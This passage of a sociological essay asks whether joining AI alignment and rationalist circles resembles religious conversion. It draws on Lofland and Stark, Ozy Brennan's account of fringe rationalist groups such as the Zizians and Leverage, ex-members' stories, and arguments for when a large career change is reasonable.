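| Bonds with members | Friends and mentors appear in many accounts, often after the person had read about the subject | Partly supported |
| Weak ties outside | Some socialise almost entirely within the networks, while others keep university posts and outside colleagues | Open |
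| Intensive interaction | Retreats, bootcamps or shared offices came before many jobs, but some people got in without them | Partly supported |

A defender of the comparison could loosen the second condition so that wanting to save the world counts as religious, but the condition would then also cover many doctors and climate campaigners.

The conditions for religious conversion that have some support here are also the least distinctive of it. A law graduate who joins the firm where she spent a summer is also at a turning point, likes her future colleagues and has worked beside them every day. Data on outside ties would be more informative, because according to *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, scholars of political movements emphasise dense networks, whereas sociologists of religion emphasise the absence of outside ties that might hold a convert back. A survey could ask newcomers to alignment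 how many close friends they had outside the two communities before they joined, and how many they have three years later. Existing surveys of the field were not designed to measure this.

The comparison also depends on who counts as a recruit. Snow and Machalek (1983) object to treating every member of a religious group as a convert, because members differ widely in commitment. Members of student groups do too. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students ate pizza and chatted about their career plans. Many people who attend such a meeting will never change those plans. The club also met under its own name, whereas Moon's followers recruited mainly by going to other groups' religious gatherings and posing as seekers.

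### Telling conversion from persuasion

One way to tell recruitment from religious conversion is to ask whether belief or friendship came first. Lofland and Stark's missionary said that when she first felt at home in the group in Korea, she "could not agree with the message intellectually." In alignment, many researchers read about the ideas first, and some of the people Vael Gates interviewed accepted an argument for alignment without having heard of the field before. But reading first does not rule out conversion. Lewis (2014), in *Social Networks and Conversion*, found that even in new religions, friends and relatives are not always the main first contact, and that the usual route into a movement changes as it develops.

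Friendship seems to matter more in turning agreement into work. Most of the researchers who agreed with Gates did nothing further, much like the people in Lofland and Stark's study who believed but gave no time or money. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, describes the same gap from inside the community. It complains of rationalists who say they believe in AI safety but do nothing about it, and asks what finally makes someone "snap" and devote their life to the problem. This language sounds like conversion, but the Freedom Summer study offers the more ordinary answer that people act on a belief when they know others who are acting on it and can show them how.

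Willingness to revise beliefs is a better test. Moon's followers attributed everything from the weather to relations between nations to good or evil spirits, and called a member's doubts an "attack of Satan", so hardly any event could count against the doctrine. *Organizing Questions*, a summary of theories of conversion, lists similar signs: converts reinterpret their past, adopt one explanation for everything, and take the group's claims literally. Effective altruists and rationalists have publicly revised some important beliefs. 80,000 Hours accepted that it had greatly overstated its effect on careers, and Lightcone closed its offices partly because its leader doubted that the community was doing good.

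Those revisions concerned the networks' own work, though, and did not change the belief in AI risk. Someone who expects an AI takeover can keep postponing the predicted date. Researchers could answer this suspicion by writing down in advance which experimental results would make them less worried, then reporting whether they changed their minds.

Some people also lose much more by leaving than others do. Moon's followers typically shared houses and paid their wages into a common fund, and two women had left their husbands and children. A machine learning engineer who loses faith in alignment research can usually find well-paid work elsewhere, but a newcomer who lives on a small grant in a colleague's house has more to lose, even if the engineer and the newcomer hold the same beliefs.

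### High-control groups around the rationalists

A few small groups on the edge of the rationalist community have come much closer to the popular idea of a cult. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), puts the number at perhaps half a dozen. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed ten people with connections to such groups, including three well-known ones:

- The Zizians were a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists. Brennan reports links between them and six violent deaths.
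- Leverage Research was an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Some of its teams came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals.
- Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Former members described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs.

Brennan traces part of the appeal to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning. They seem to promise that readers can learn to think better, solve their problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Some readers arrive hoping for an authority who will improve them and give them a role. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky has shown little interest in being that authority, but other people have offered to be.

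Many members of the dysfunctional groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rent. This fits Lofland and Stark's idea of tension, but Brennan gives a counterexample. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The house helped him do both, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charities.

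Brennan thinks the difference lay in how people spent their days. Residents of Benton House learned to drive, got jobs and played games. Members of the dysfunctional groups spent up to ten hours at a time in tense conversations about one another's motives. Even within Leverage, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more normal. The Center for Applied Rationality also worked on psychology, but it mostly tested techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and it dropped techniques that did not seem to help.

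Isolation made things worse. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated within the group, and got meals, transport and therapy through it. Each arrangement seemed considerate or thrifty, but some people were helpless after they left. Brennan also notes that someone who meets four believers and no critics will think everyone agrees.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause, and that isolation and pressure only added to them. The Zizians had argued for years for a version of decision theory on which a person should always escalate when threatened. If the interviewees are right, the process was almost the reverse of Lofland and Stark's theory, in which people come to believe what their friends believe. Former members may prefer an explanation that makes them thinkers who followed an argument too far, but friendship does not easily explain the case of one man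 accused of a killing, who apparently had little contact with the group's founder beyond reading her blog.

Ordinary recruitment into alignment differs in the respect Brennan considers most important, because a MATS fellow or an engineer at an AI company writes code and papers that can visibly fail, and usually has a supervisor and an employer. The connection is with people who are inspired by the field but can't get a job in it. Other jobs can seem pointless to someone who believes that AI may soon kill everyone but lacks the skills to help. Brennan describes such people being rejected repeatedly, moving from one small grant to another or, if they are unlucky, joining a group that promises to fix whatever is holding them back. Brennan asks rationalists to be honest about the odds of getting a job in AI safety and to stop treating other lives as less worthwhile. Even the training programmes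 turn many people away, and MATS rejects most of its applicants.

Brennan's sources included ex-partners and the father of their child's best friend. These ties gave Brennan unusual access, but another interviewer might have heard different stories. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional", in Brennan's paraphrase. Nobody has counted dysfunctional groups in comparable communities, so the interviewee could be right.

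### People who left or were put off

Not all former members describe leaving as an escape. One man from Black Lotus acknowledged the abuse but told Brennan that the camp had also gotten him out of a dead-end job and shown him that he could manage a team of a dozen people. Another member said the leader's teaching that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives had done more harm than the drugs or the sexual misconduct, and that it took a long time to trust people again.

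Leaving effective altruism can be much less dramatic. The interviewee in mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) first encountered its ideas at 16 or 17, when a philosophy class read Peter Singer's essay on famine and the duty to give. An argument drew them in before any friend did. They recall that the movement began with effective giving and only later turned to the long-term future. A convert to a religion with a fixed doctrine would be less likely to see its priorities change in this way.

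Academics who kept their distance often objected to the quality of the thinking. David Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims on the site about how AI systems would behave led established researchers to place its users on "mount stupid", the point at which people know least and feel most certain. According to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, many technology leaders who share rationalist ideas avoid the label because it has long attracted ridicule. Ridicule may keep away people who would have found the arguments reasonable, so that a higher share of those who join don't mind seeming odd.

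Accounts of leaving a movement can be as unreliable as accounts of joining one. McKinnon, who re-examined Lofland and Stark's theory, points out that people reconstruct their life stories throughout adulthood, most sharply after a conversion. Someone who left a movement bitterly may likewise remember more pressure than they noticed at the time.

### When a large career change is reasonable

*The AI Messiah*, a post on the EA Forum, compares fears about AI with belief in a coming messiah. One commenter partly agreed, saying that effective altruists resemble religious fundamentalists in taking strange ideas seriously, and guessed that an unusual number of senior effective altruists used to be fundamentalists. The commenter still felt justified in making a career of AI safety because they thought the community was better than average at judging evidence. This is a weak defence by itself, since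 members of most groups think well of their own judgement.

A better defence, which does not depend on the group, is that good evidence can make it reasonable to change one's life as much as many converts do. Suppose a surgeon reads about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, retrains as a microbiologist, takes a pay cut and makes new friends in the laboratory. She talks about millions of deaths and urges her old colleagues to join her. She does not need to be certain, because a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster on that scale could justify her decision. She could also say what would lower her estimate.

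Alignment researchers can make the same defence to the extent that outsiders can check their reasons. Samuel Bowman pointed his colleagues to test scores they could look up. The risk of an AI takeover is harder to check than the risk of resistant bacteria, because nobody has observed a takeover, so newcomers have to rely more on arguments and other people's judgement. If fifty researchers came to the same view mainly because they liked and trusted one another, their agreement adds little support to the argument that convinced the first of them, but it doesn't refute that argument.

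Newcomers can also limit how much they stake on the argument, as Neel Nanda did by trying three internships before he settled on the field.
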